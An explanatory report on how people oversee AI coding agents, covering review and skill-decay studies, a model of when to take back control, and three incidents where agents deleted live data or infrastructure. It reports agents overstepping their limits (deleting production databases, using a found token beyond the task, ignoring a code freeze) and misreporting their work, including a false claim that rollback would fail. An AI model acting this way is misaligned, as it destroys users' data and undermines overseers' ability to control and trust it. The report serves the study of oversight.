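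Users seem to pay more attention to plans than to commands. In Anthropic's August figures, they rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. Plans come up less often, and judging one requires users to think about what they want, so reviewing the plan may be the best chance to catch a missing rule about vouchers. But this helps only if the plan mentions the choice, and even a user who reads the plan carefully can accept it too easily.

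In a randomised trial reported in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), fifty professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour on questions of judgement, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. Because the option was random, the analysts' prior views cannot explain such a high rate. Many of these questions have more than one reasonable answer, so following the agent was not necessarily a mistake. But an expert who formally keeps the important decisions may in practice hand many of them to the agent.

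### What users say goes wrong

Mittal and colleagues looked for failures in 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, most written by people using agents for coding. They counted cases where an agent did the work in a way the user had not expected, and excluded those where it was unable to solve the problem. An AI classifier found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts, and the researchers sorted the failures into 23 types. The most common were continuing without making progress (15%), ignoring an explicit instruction (13%), departing from the expected course of work, such as an agreed plan (12%), and misreporting what the agent had done (10%).

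The researchers then asked 73 experienced users, nearly half of them software engineers, to read short scenarios and rate how serious each type of failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They generally rated the more serious types as harder to notice (the correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61). For example, an agent that bypasses a security control leaves less trace in the conversation than one that flatters its user.

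These ratings are opinions about scenarios and don't measure how often people catch failures. People may also rate a failure as more serious because it sounds hard to detect. Participants who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than did those who only found it plausible. But people know only about the failures they noticed, so their experience probably makes detection look easier than it is.

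To keep control after an agent failed, the professional users most often changed its instructions, which made up 36% of the longer-term remedies they described. This takes little effort but is poorly suited to agents that ignore instructions. When an agent had overstepped its authority, users more often restricted its permissions, and when it had misreported its work, they checked more of it by hand. One participant had learned to inspect every changed line before accepting it "rather than trusting the agent's summary".

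### Failures that reached the public record

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classified 695 incidents between people and AI agents, from chatbots and smart speakers to coding agents. Three of its 12 types of failure correspond to the chances of noticing an error (*d*) and of stopping it in time (*i*). An incident can appear in more than one row.

| Failure | Part of the formula | Incidents | Where the agent led the work |
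|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people | *d* | 152 | 38 |
| The error was visible, but there was no real chance to stop it | *i* | 60 | 54 |
| Someone tried to stop the agent or hand over to a person, and it did not work | *i* | 42 | 17 |

In nearly all the cases where people had no chance to intervene, the agent was leading the work while the person delegated, approved or watched. Speed is one reason people could not intervene. One coding agent, for example, deleted a company's database and backups in about nine seconds. Intervention can also fail, as when a telecommunications company's agent kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it.

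The researchers started from two public collections of AI incidents, which held 3,754 records in June 2026. They searched for the names of known agent products, for records tagged as involving agents, and for the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They read the news reports behind each one and excluded 255, for instance because no agent was involved or no harm had occurred.

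The counts cannot be converted into rates because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without an incident. The collections also depend on what journalists and the public report, which favours dramatic failures. The researchers checked 280 of the records their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests that the search missed around 230 in total. An error that nobody discovers cannot enter such a collection, so the 152 "undetected" errors are ones that someone detected late. Wang and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions from the relative sizes of their categories.

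Their analysis of why safeguards failed doesn't depend on the counts. A prohibition typed into a request is one of several instructions the model might not follow, whereas a permission setting can make the action impossible. Even a technical barrier can fail if the agent inherits the access of the person it is working for. They add that people can come to approve actions without checking them, as Anthropic's experiment with planted commands also suggests.

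### Twice as many changes to review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to code review at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers to double their output with AI. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

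AI may not account for all of the increase. The researchers compared developers who had started using it with colleagues in the same months and estimated a gain of about 1.5 times at April 2026 levels of use. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, so developers were not simply cutting their work into smaller pieces.

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. AI reviewers filled much of the gap.

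| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | About 19% | About 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |

About half of all pull requests received a human approval without comment, both before and after. Reviewers with twice the load mostly added approvals of this kind, so hurried reading is a more likely explanation than careful reading that found nothing wrong.

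Human review has also thinned in open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined projects from 224 organisations working on AI. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's output of code rose by 183%. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate on changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% on other changes. Reviewers were therefore writing roughly as many comments as before on nearly three times as much code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by a person working with an AI agent closed without any explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code they were changing got theirs approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did.

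### What reversions reveal

He and colleagues did not find the rise in reversions (changes that developers later undo) that one might expect if reviewers were missing more errors. Reversions fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

The steady share of reversions is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If agents had been breaking the product every day, someone would have noticed and reverted the changes. But people revert a change only when they find an error, trace it to that change, and decide that undoing the change is easier than fixing it. A steady share of reversions can therefore hide a growing problem, as an example with invented numbers shows.

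| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Changes containing an error | 50 | 100 |
| Errors that get past review | 20 | 60 |
| Errors found later and reverted | 10 | 20 |
| Reversions as a share of changes | 1% | 1% |
| Errors nobody has found | 10 | 40 |

In this example, agents make errors as often as people did. Reviewers catch 40% of them instead of 60%, and developers later find a third of the rest instead of half, perhaps because fewer people have read the code. The reversion rate stays at 1% while the number of hidden errors quadruples. With different numbers, the same 1% could be good news, for instance if AI reviewers had begun catching errors that people used to miss. The voucher mistake might never lead to a reversion, since the program does not crash and customers are unlikely to complain about free delivery.

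He and colleagues acknowledge that reversions and follow-up fixes miss many defects, outages and maintenance problems. They also estimated that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Developers may have been using AI to clear a backlog of old bugs or repairing new ones, but the researchers had no data to distinguish the two.

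Researchers could measure *d* directly by planting known faults in agents' code and counting how many of them reviewers catch. The closest 2026 experiment is Anthropic's, which planted commands instead. Its 13.6% result should not be applied to code reviewers, who usually have more time and see a whole change at once, but it shows that such an experiment is feasible with over a thousand people.

### A model of when to take back control

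A supervisor who notices an error still has to decide whether to correct it and let the agent continue, or take over. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) treat this as a mathematical problem in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* They begin with a recorded session in which a coding agent tried to read a file from the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. Later it claimed that a piece of setup was missing, although it had already seen it in the code. They ask whether the first mistake should make a supervisor more worried about the next.

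In the model, either a person directs the work with AI assistance or the agent works alone. While a person is in charge, the supervisor chooses what to do and how much effort to put into checking. At any time, the supervisor also chooses how urgently to switch modes. The aim is to maximise the project's progress and final quality, minus penalties for human work, checking, handovers and instability.

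Errors come in clusters, because an agent may build on its own mistake. With only one type of error, a simplified version of the error rate is

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + (1 - c)\sum_k \phi(t - t_k)$$

Here *μ* is the background rate, *t*ₖ is the time of each past error, *φ* is the extra risk from that error, which fades with time, and *c* is the checking effort from 0 to 1. Suppose the background rate is 0.1 errors an hour, and each error initially adds 0.4 to the rate, an amount that halves every hour. With one error just now and another an hour ago, the rate without checking is 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.7, seven times the background rate. A checking effort of 0.75 reduces it to 0.25. After four hours with no new errors, the rate would be about 0.14 even without checking, and handing the work back to the agent becomes reasonable again.

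The researchers used a learning program to find a good rule for switching control between the agent and a person in simulations. On their combined measure, where higher is better, the rule scored −93.6 when the agent started in charge, compared with −98.1 for leaving the agent in charge throughout. When a person started in charge, the rule scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for leaving the person in charge throughout. The rule gave the person control for more of the time when past errors added more to the risk of new ones. When the agent started in charge, the person had control 0.9% of the time if past errors added half the standard extra risk, 46% at the standard level and 74% at one and a half times that level.

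Cost mattered about as much. Raising the fixed cost of human work from 25% below the standard level to 25% above it cut the human share from 76% to 14%. A higher fee for each handover made whoever started, person or agent, more likely to stay in charge.

The scores come from a simulated project, so they support the logic of the rule but not any particular threshold for real work. The evidence that errors cluster is more direct but limited. In recorded coding sessions, knowing about earlier errors improved predictions of later ones, but the test covered only 52 errors in 78 sessions.

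The model also leaves out much of the out-of-the-loop problem. Its supervisor learns of each error promptly, and its human controller is just as capable, and faces the same handover penalty, after a day away as after a minute. A more realistic penalty would grow while the agent works alone, because the person has more unfamiliar code to understand and may be losing skill. That would favour taking over earlier, or returning often enough to stay familiar with the work. Yan and colleagues point out that delays in detecting errors could make sustained supervision more valuable.

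### Whether anyone still has to read the code

The first argument for giving up line-by-line reading is that a company can't keep tripling its code while adding only 50% more reviewers and expect each line to get the same attention. Tests and AI reviewers can examine every change without the lapses that boredom causes in people. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier's performance stayed flat over long sessions while people's fell. Haldar noted that programmers already trust compilers without checking their output line by line.

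Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, argues that an agent's freedom should depend on how well someone can verify the result. At the most autonomous end, a managing agent checks other agents' work and returns to people "with only the decisions that must be made by a human". This seems right for a change with a precise definition of success, such as rewriting a function to run faster with identical results. Automatically comparing the old and new versions on millions of inputs gives better evidence that the rewrite is correct than a tired colleague's approval does.

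The argument is weaker for errors in the request. Suppose three automatic checks each catch 80% of coding errors, independently of one another. Together they miss only 0.8%. But if one error in ten comes from something the request left out, and all three checks take the request as given, the share that gets through is

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2^3 \approx 10.7\%$$

Adding a fourth check of the same kind would barely change this. The checks' independence is also doubtful, because AI reviewers trained similarly to the agent that wrote the code may share its blind spots. He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate AI reviewers.

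Reading code also gives someone the knowledge to repair it. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". If the automatic checks fail on a system whose code nobody has read, the person taking over has to learn how it works during the emergency.

Bodkin and colleagues propose spot checks rather than a return to reading everything. They want independent auditors to pick some pieces of work at AI laboratories and ask the people responsible to explain, without AI help, the design, how the code behaves and the reasons for their choices. Different people could answer different questions, but someone would have to be able to answer each important one. If nobody could, any release that depends on the work would have to wait. At the online shop, an auditor would need to ask only which total the £50 applied to and who had decided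 that.

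## What coding with AI does to programmers' skill

Bodkin and colleagues propose that auditors ask programmers to explain code without AI help. The auditors will get good answers only if the programmers can still follow the code. Coding by hand exercises the skills of writing code, finding faults in it and deciding what it should do, all at the same time.

Programmers who give an agent a goal no longer write most of the code. They still practise making decisions, but only about the choices they think to include in the request. In the voucher example, the agent chose which total counted towards free delivery, so the programmer got no practice at that decision. Programmers keep practising fault-finding if they read each change and investigate failed tests, but not if they accept whatever passes.

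In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers reported that with AI they did practically the same amount of finding and fixing bugs, but less often stepped through code with a debugger, a tool that runs a program one line at a time. They also felt less control over the design and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. If these reports are accurate, developers using AI trace fewer bugs by hand, and specifying goals has not given them more say over design.

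### Learning an unfamiliar library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at Anthropic on how well programmers learn a new tool when AI can do the work for them. The tool was Trio, a library (ready-made code that other programs can use) for writing programs that do several things at once. The 52 participants all used the programming language Python at least weekly, and none had used Trio.

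All participants received written instructions and could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could read their code and write a complete solution on request. Both groups had 35 minutes for two tasks. The first was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and the second was to write a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Both groups then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

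| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the tasks | About 23 minutes | About 25 minutes |
| Finished the second task | 26 of 26 | 22 of 26 |
| Median number of errors met on the way | 1 | 3 |
| Average quiz score | 50% | 65–67% |

Anthropic gives the second group's quiz score as 67% in its text and about 65% in its chart. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which fits the lower figure better. The difference in scores is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01), but the difference in time could easily be. Some people saved little time because they spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant.

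The gap was widest on debugging questions, which asked what was wrong with a piece of code and why, and narrowest on questions about reading code. The group without AI ran into more of the errors that Trio produces when a programmer misunderstands it and had to resolve them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is how that group learned to debug. This explanation is plausible, though they had not planned to break the results down by question type. Of the skills tested, debugging is the closest to what a supervisor of a coding agent needs, so weaker debugging skill would lower the chance of noticing an error (*d* in the earlier formula).

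Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but over half had been coding for seven years or more. The AI group scored lower on average at every level of experience, so long experience evidently did not stop people from learning less about something new when they used AI.

### How participants used the assistant

The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups by how they had worked.

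| What they did | People | Quiz score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed everything over | 4 | 35% | 22 |
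| Kept asking the AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly level with the group that had no AI. But these people chose how to work, and the more curious half of the no-AI group probably also beat that group's average, so the comparison does not show that AI is harmless to people who use it thoughtfully. The table shows which habits went with learning in very small groups, but not whether adopting a habit would raise anyone's score.

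Participants who retyped the AI's code did no better on the quiz than those who pasted it, so thinking about the code probably helps more than typing it.

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the engineer Sean Goedecke questions whether Shen and Tamkin's paper proves that AI makes developers worse, as some readers concluded. The paper supports the narrower claim that developers using AI failed to learn a new skill in a session of about an hour, with a quiz straight afterwards and no job depending on the result. Nobody lost a skill they already had. The developers used a chat assistant, so the experiment cannot show what months of work with agents would do. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to hinder learning more, because they require even less of the user.

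### Students with agents, and exams without them

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students, with about five years of coding experience on average, build a web version of a game like noughts and crosses. One group used a real coding agent that edited their files directly. The other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

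The agent users finished sooner and their games worked better, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code, a difference researchers conventionally call large. Everyone then had to add three features with only the chatbot to help. The agent users did slightly better at this, but only because they started from better code. When the researchers adjusted for that, the agent users did worse.

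A person who takes over from an agent may therefore receive a program in good condition but understand little of it. How well the takeover goes depends on both the program's condition and the person's understanding. The finished work also doesn't reliably show who understands it. When students had the agent, those with weaker backgrounds submitted games as accurate as those of stronger students, but understood less of what they had submitted.

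The comparison group in this experiment had a limited chatbot, so the experiment compares two kinds of AI help. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) compared ChatGPT with ordinary web search. Its 55 students, who were taking or had recently finished a first programming course, solved three short problems. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the problems and the web search group 69%. On questions about the work immediately afterwards, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the web search group 53%. Two days later the scores were 39% and 52%, so the gap lasted but did not clearly grow. However, remembering the details of an exercise is a narrower skill than being able to program.

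Results from whole courses are less worrying. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies of programming students published up to 2025.

| AI in the exam | Effect of having had AI, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Not allowed | −0.06 | −0.36 to 0.24 |
| Allowed | +0.76 | 0.24 to 1.28 |

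Students who had learned with AI did much better than others when they could keep using it, and about the same when they could not. The interval for the result without AI includes both a moderate loss and a small gain, but the average is far from the 0.74 standard deviation gap that Shen and Tamkin found after one session.

The most likely reason is that a course offers many chances to learn the same thing. A student who lets ChatGPT do one exercise still has lectures, more exercises and an exam to revise for. AI can therefore reduce what people learn from one task without reducing what they learn over a term, as long as something else makes them learn the material. Programmers at work often have no exam to make them do so. The pooled studies also mostly tested earlier chatbots, which did less of the work than agents do now.

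### How fast experienced developers thought they were

Research on experienced developers has mostly measured speed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial run in early 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers chose 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mainly used the code editor Cursor with two of Anthropic's Claude models.

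*IACDM* (2026), a paper proposing a method for AI-assisted development, reports that the developers expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. Their tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. The true slowdown could have been anywhere from 2% to 39%, so even the low estimate contradicts their belief that AI had sped them up.

The slowdown result is out of date because the tools have changed so much. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and their tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits' tasks took 4% less time with AI, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference to the time taken.

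METR thinks the real speed-up was probably larger and calls its data unreliable. Many developers refused to join because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks for the same reason, and one participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Developers who ran several agents at once could not easily say how long each task had taken.

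The first trial had a milder version of this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes also holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, so the 2025 result may have missed some of the work on which AI helped most.

METR (2026) used records of coding sessions from January 2026 to estimate that seven of its staff did their agent-assisted tasks between 1.5 and 13 times faster, and called this a soft upper limit on the true gain. One reason the estimate may be too high is that people with agents take on extra jobs that would not have been worth doing by hand.

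The refusals show how strongly developers prefer to have AI. They don't establish that developers have lost skill, because the trial did not test what they could still do without it. One developer compared coding the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, but a person can dislike walking and still be able to do it.

### After months with agents

Nobody appears to have published a test of experienced programmers' unaided skill before and after months of work with agents. Maier and colleagues list this among the studies the field still needs. The existing evidence comes from records of what developers do and from what they say about themselves.

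In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers in 103 software projects before and after they started using agents, along with 228 developers in projects without agents. The agent users put as much effort into coding as before, did somewhat more testing, and wrote descriptions of proposed changes that were 77% longer. Their reviews became quicker and less detailed, but so did reviews in the projects without agents. These results are evidence against the fear that agents make developers stop trying, but they are weaker evidence about skill, partly because agents may have written some of the extra tests and descriptions.

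Many developers say they understand less when they code with AI. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people, 93% reported that AI had solved a problem for them that they then did not understand, and only 25% said they read every line of AI-written code before running it. Most of the junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) thought learning through AI was shallower than learning through reading, research and trial and error. In *Stack Underflow*, Malouf (2026) asks how engineers can manage work they are forgetting how to do.

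Other developers report gains. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, asked 331 Microsoft developers what AI now lets them do. About 37% described work they couldn't do before, and 12% described new kinds of work, such as directing agents. Some had learned new skills from the AI and had also spelled out standards they used to apply without thinking, so that the AI could follow them.

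People may judge their understanding more accurately than their speed, so the 2025 trial may not be a reason to distrust all such self-reports. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, agent users rated their own understanding lower, and students' ratings matched their test results fairly well. In the Trio experiment, the people without AI correctly reported learning more. But these participants were judging a task they had just finished. A developer who has not worked without AI for a year has had little chance to notice which skills have faded.

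A study from another profession suggests that skills can fade substantially. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes research by Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, on accountants who had used an automated system for more than ten years. When it was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The system did not use AI, and the accountants' loss of skill resembles that of the airline pilots who could no longer navigate well without the flight computer.

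### Compilers and the skills nobody misses

Losing a skill is not always worth preventing. Haldar's example is the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the processor. Few programmers miss writing those instructions themselves, and they have used the time to build larger things. On this view, experts could also stop reading ordinary code and concentrate on design.

In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, 39% of respondents thought senior developers gain most from AI and 20% thought juniors do, which fits the idea that judgement matters more when AI does the typing. But the developers in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* felt they had less control over design. Both could be true if developers are attempting bigger projects but deciding less about how each one fits together.

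The comparison between compilers and coding agents also depends on where faults occur. When a compiled program misbehaves, the mistake is almost always in the code the programmer wrote, so the programmer can find and fix it without looking at the processor's instructions. When a programmer gives an agent a sensible request in English, the agent's code may still be wrong, and then someone has to look at that code.

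A programming language also has precise rules for what each line means, and a compiler has to preserve that meaning. An instruction in English has no such rules, so "Make delivery free on orders of £50 or more" leaves open how vouchers count towards the £50. A better agent would notice this and ask, but someone would still have to know the shop's answer.

The earlier formula gives a rough test of how reliable agents would have to be if programmers could no longer find faults in code. In the invented example, specifying goals was safer than working by hand once the machine's error rate fell below 0.95%, even if the expert caught none of its errors. The test applies to agents only if their error rate includes misread requests and their errors are not much more serious than human ones.

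Someone must also be able to repair the failures that remain. Very few programmers can fix a compiler, but those few are enough because compilers rarely break and everyone uses the same ones. Agents produce different code for every customer, so a small group of specialists could not know it all. Either the agents would have to repair their own faults reliably, or the code would have to be clear enough for a specialist to learn in time to fix it.

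Agents may meet these conditions much sooner for some work than for the rest. They are closest for work with an exact test of success, such as speeding up a function. A company could reasonably let its programmers forget how to do that by hand while requiring them to stay able to debug its payment system. But beginners have traditionally learned to debug payment systems by first fixing easy things, and they could lose that practice as trainee surgeons lost theirs.

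### Keeping the skill

The easiest remedy is to use AI differently. In *Agentic Skill Decay*, Osmani (2026) advises newcomers to form a hypothesis before prompting, read the changes, predict what might fail and sometimes work through a problem by hand. This is one engineer's opinion, but the high scorers in the Trio experiment worked in a similar way.

People can also review more actively. In the game-building experiment, the seven students who accepted the agent's changes file by file scored 78% on the questions about their code, while the six who let changes through automatically scored 62%. These groups were small, and the students who reviewed file by file knew more to begin with. They still scored below the average of the students who had written their own code. Reviewing code seems to be at best a partial substitute for writing it.

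Toolmakers could build some of this into the agents. Claude Code and ChatGPT already have learning modes, which Anthropic recommends but did not test in the experiment. Balepur and colleagues suggest that agents push back when a user just pastes in the task description, and that developers train them to write shorter, more readable code. *Agents That Teach* (2026) argues for agents that help developers keep learning while they work. The obstacle is demand, since students in the experiment preferred the agent even though they knew they understood less with it. One of them called the more restrictive chatbot "totally useless".

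Teachers can require understanding by testing it directly. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) describes an introductory course that permitted AI but interviewed students about their code. Exam scores stayed within about two percentage points of those in earlier terms, and none of the differences was statistically significant. This is encouraging for a course that stopped restricting AI, but the teachers changed the classroom format at the same time, so the effect of the interviews is unknown. Teaching students how to use AI can also improve their habits. In *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026), a semester-long randomised trial, brief lessons led students to write prompts better suited to learning, though this doesn't show that they became better programmers.

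Working developers could regularly practice without the agent, as Bainbridge recommended for plant operators. This is much safer than hand-flying an airliner with passengers aboard, because practice code need never reach a customer. It takes working time, however, and no trial has shown how much practice is enough. A company could test this by giving a randomly chosen group of developers one day a week without AI, then comparing their unaided debugging with that of the other developers after six months. Finding volunteers would be the hardest part, judging by METR's experience.

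## Production failures caused by coding agents and who answered for them

Regular practice without an agent helps programmers find faults in code they have time to inspect. It helps less when the agent acts directly on a production system, the live version of a program that customers use. In three incidents between July 2025 and April 2026, coding agents reportedly deleted live data or infrastructure, apparently without anyone's approval. The people and companies involved then disagreed about whose failure it was.

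### Replit and the shared database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, spent nine days building an app for its members with an agent from Replit, whose platform writes and hosts software. Fortune (2025) reports that he had put the project under a "code and action freeze", which barred the agent from changing anything. The agent deleted the live database anyway. SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding* reports that the database held records of 1,206 executives and over 1,196 companies, and that the agent had already received eleven warnings in capital letters.

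The freeze was only an instruction, and Replit had no setting to enforce it. The agent also had direct access to the live data because the platform used one database for both testing and real use, although Lemkin's team had assumed there were two.

Lemkin learned of the deletion only after it was complete. He could still undo it, but the agent told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. He tried one anyway and recovered the data. SaaStr describes the agent's statement as an attempt at concealment. By its own account, however, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so the statement may have been a wrong guess. A user who believed it would have given up on recoverable data. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement.

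### Amazon and the Kiro agent

In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused a 13-hour disruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing arm, in December 2025. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, engineers had asked Kiro to make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", the set of resources the software ran on.

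Amazon published a rebuttal blaming "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls. The two accounts differ on several points.

| Question | Financial Times' sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Kiro deleted the environment | An engineer's access settings were wrong |
| Role of AI | Engineers let the agent work without intervening | A coincidence |
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
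| Other outages | At least one more involving AI tools | No second event affected AWS |

They agree that the agent had more access than it should have. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that by default Kiro asks for permission before acting, but the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected" (*AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage*). Kiro's changes normally need approval from two people, according to *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (Hart, 2026). Here Kiro had its operator's permissions, which let it proceed without that approval.

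The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* reports that, according to Amazon, the incident affected only one service, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of two regions in mainland China. Amazon says no customer contacted it about the interruption. In its statement, Amazon does not say when anyone noticed the problem or tried to stop it.

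Amazon correctly argues that the same access error could have caused trouble with any tool, or with a person typing commands, but the error explains only why the deletion was possible. If the press account is right, the agent also chose deletion over a milder repair. An engineer might have made the same choice. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, though its statement gives no figures.

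flyingpenguin's blog post *AWS in Panic Mode to Coverup AI Caused Outage* argues that the label "user error" hides AWS's decision to let agents inherit an operator's access without requiring a colleague's review. AWS has since made peer review mandatory for production access. The change doesn't prove that AWS was negligent, but it does show that AWS, and not only the engineer, could have prevented the deletion.

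### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system. The agent found that a login credential did not match and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume that held the live database at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

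The agent's task did not give it the access to do this. Crane explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent searched for a token, a string of characters that works like a password between programs, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the same token could also delete volumes. The deletion took one command and nine seconds, with no request for confirmation.

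ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* reports that Crane was monitoring the agent but could do nothing. He responded quickly, alerting Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the command had finished about nine minutes and 50 seconds earlier. The backups Railway kept in the same volume were also lost, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old.

The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway later recovered the missing data, as it confirmed to Live Science (*I violated every principle I was given*). Crane wrote his widely shared post before the recovery, so its description of the loss as permanent is out of date. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to Euronews' *An AI agent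 deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026).

Crane and Railway still disagree about whether a token's access could be limited. Crane wrote that Railway had no way to do this. In Railway's response, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds of token that customers could have chosen. But he concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave too much access.

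Railway's website already gave users 48 hours to reverse the deletion of a volume. The agent used Railway's API, which had no such delay.

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain. It replied that it had guessed the command would affect only staging and had broken the rules in its instructions. Many headlines called the reply a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent issued the command because, as Live Science cautions, language models can produce a plausible apology for almost anything. The record of the command is much better evidence of what happened.

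### Who accepted the blame

| Incident | User or employer | Platform or tool maker |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | SaaStr half-admitted fault for assuming there were two databases | Replit's chief executive called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered a refund |
| AWS | Amazon blamed an engineer's access settings | Amazon, which also makes Kiro, denied that AI was the cause |
| PocketOS | Crane blamed Cursor and Railway | Railway accepted that its deletion command and token process needed changing |

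Replit offered a refund, according to SFist's *Local company's AI agent panics, deletes production data, then hallucinates a cover-up* (2025). Replit and Railway each accepted blame for a specific problem that they could fix in days. An agent's tendency to choose a destructive shortcut is much harder to fix, and Railway treated it as an unavoidable risk that hosting companies must now design for.

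At AWS, the same company employed the engineer, made the tool and provided the hosting, so it had no outside party to blame and the engineer was the nearest person available. Amazon may be right about the settings, but a company in that position has an obvious interest in an explanation that doesn't blame its product.

Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *C'est entièrement la faute de ce type* that much of the online reaction to PocketOS blamed the founder. That judgement is partly fair. Crane's company had left a powerful token where the agent could read it and had no recent backup elsewhere, although Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deleted its backups. But blame usually requires knowledge as well as control. Crane had control over where the token was kept but, unlike Railway, did not know what it could do.

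### What the companies changed

Replit began creating separate test and live databases automatically, and limited the agent to the test database by default. It also made restoring an earlier version easier, gave the agent access to its documentation and announced a mode in which users can plan without changing anything. *Production databases*, in Replit's current documentation, confirms that a published app now gets its own live database. SaaStr welcomed the changes but pointed out that a planning mode still doesn't enforce a freeze.

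Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs and delayed the deletion of backups as well.

These remedies mostly do not depend on anyone's vigilance. The earlier formula for harm has no term for undoing an error, but adding one is simple. Let *r* be the chance that someone can reverse an uncaught error before it does lasting damage:

$$\text{Harm per task} = e \times (1 - d \times i) \times (1 - r)$$

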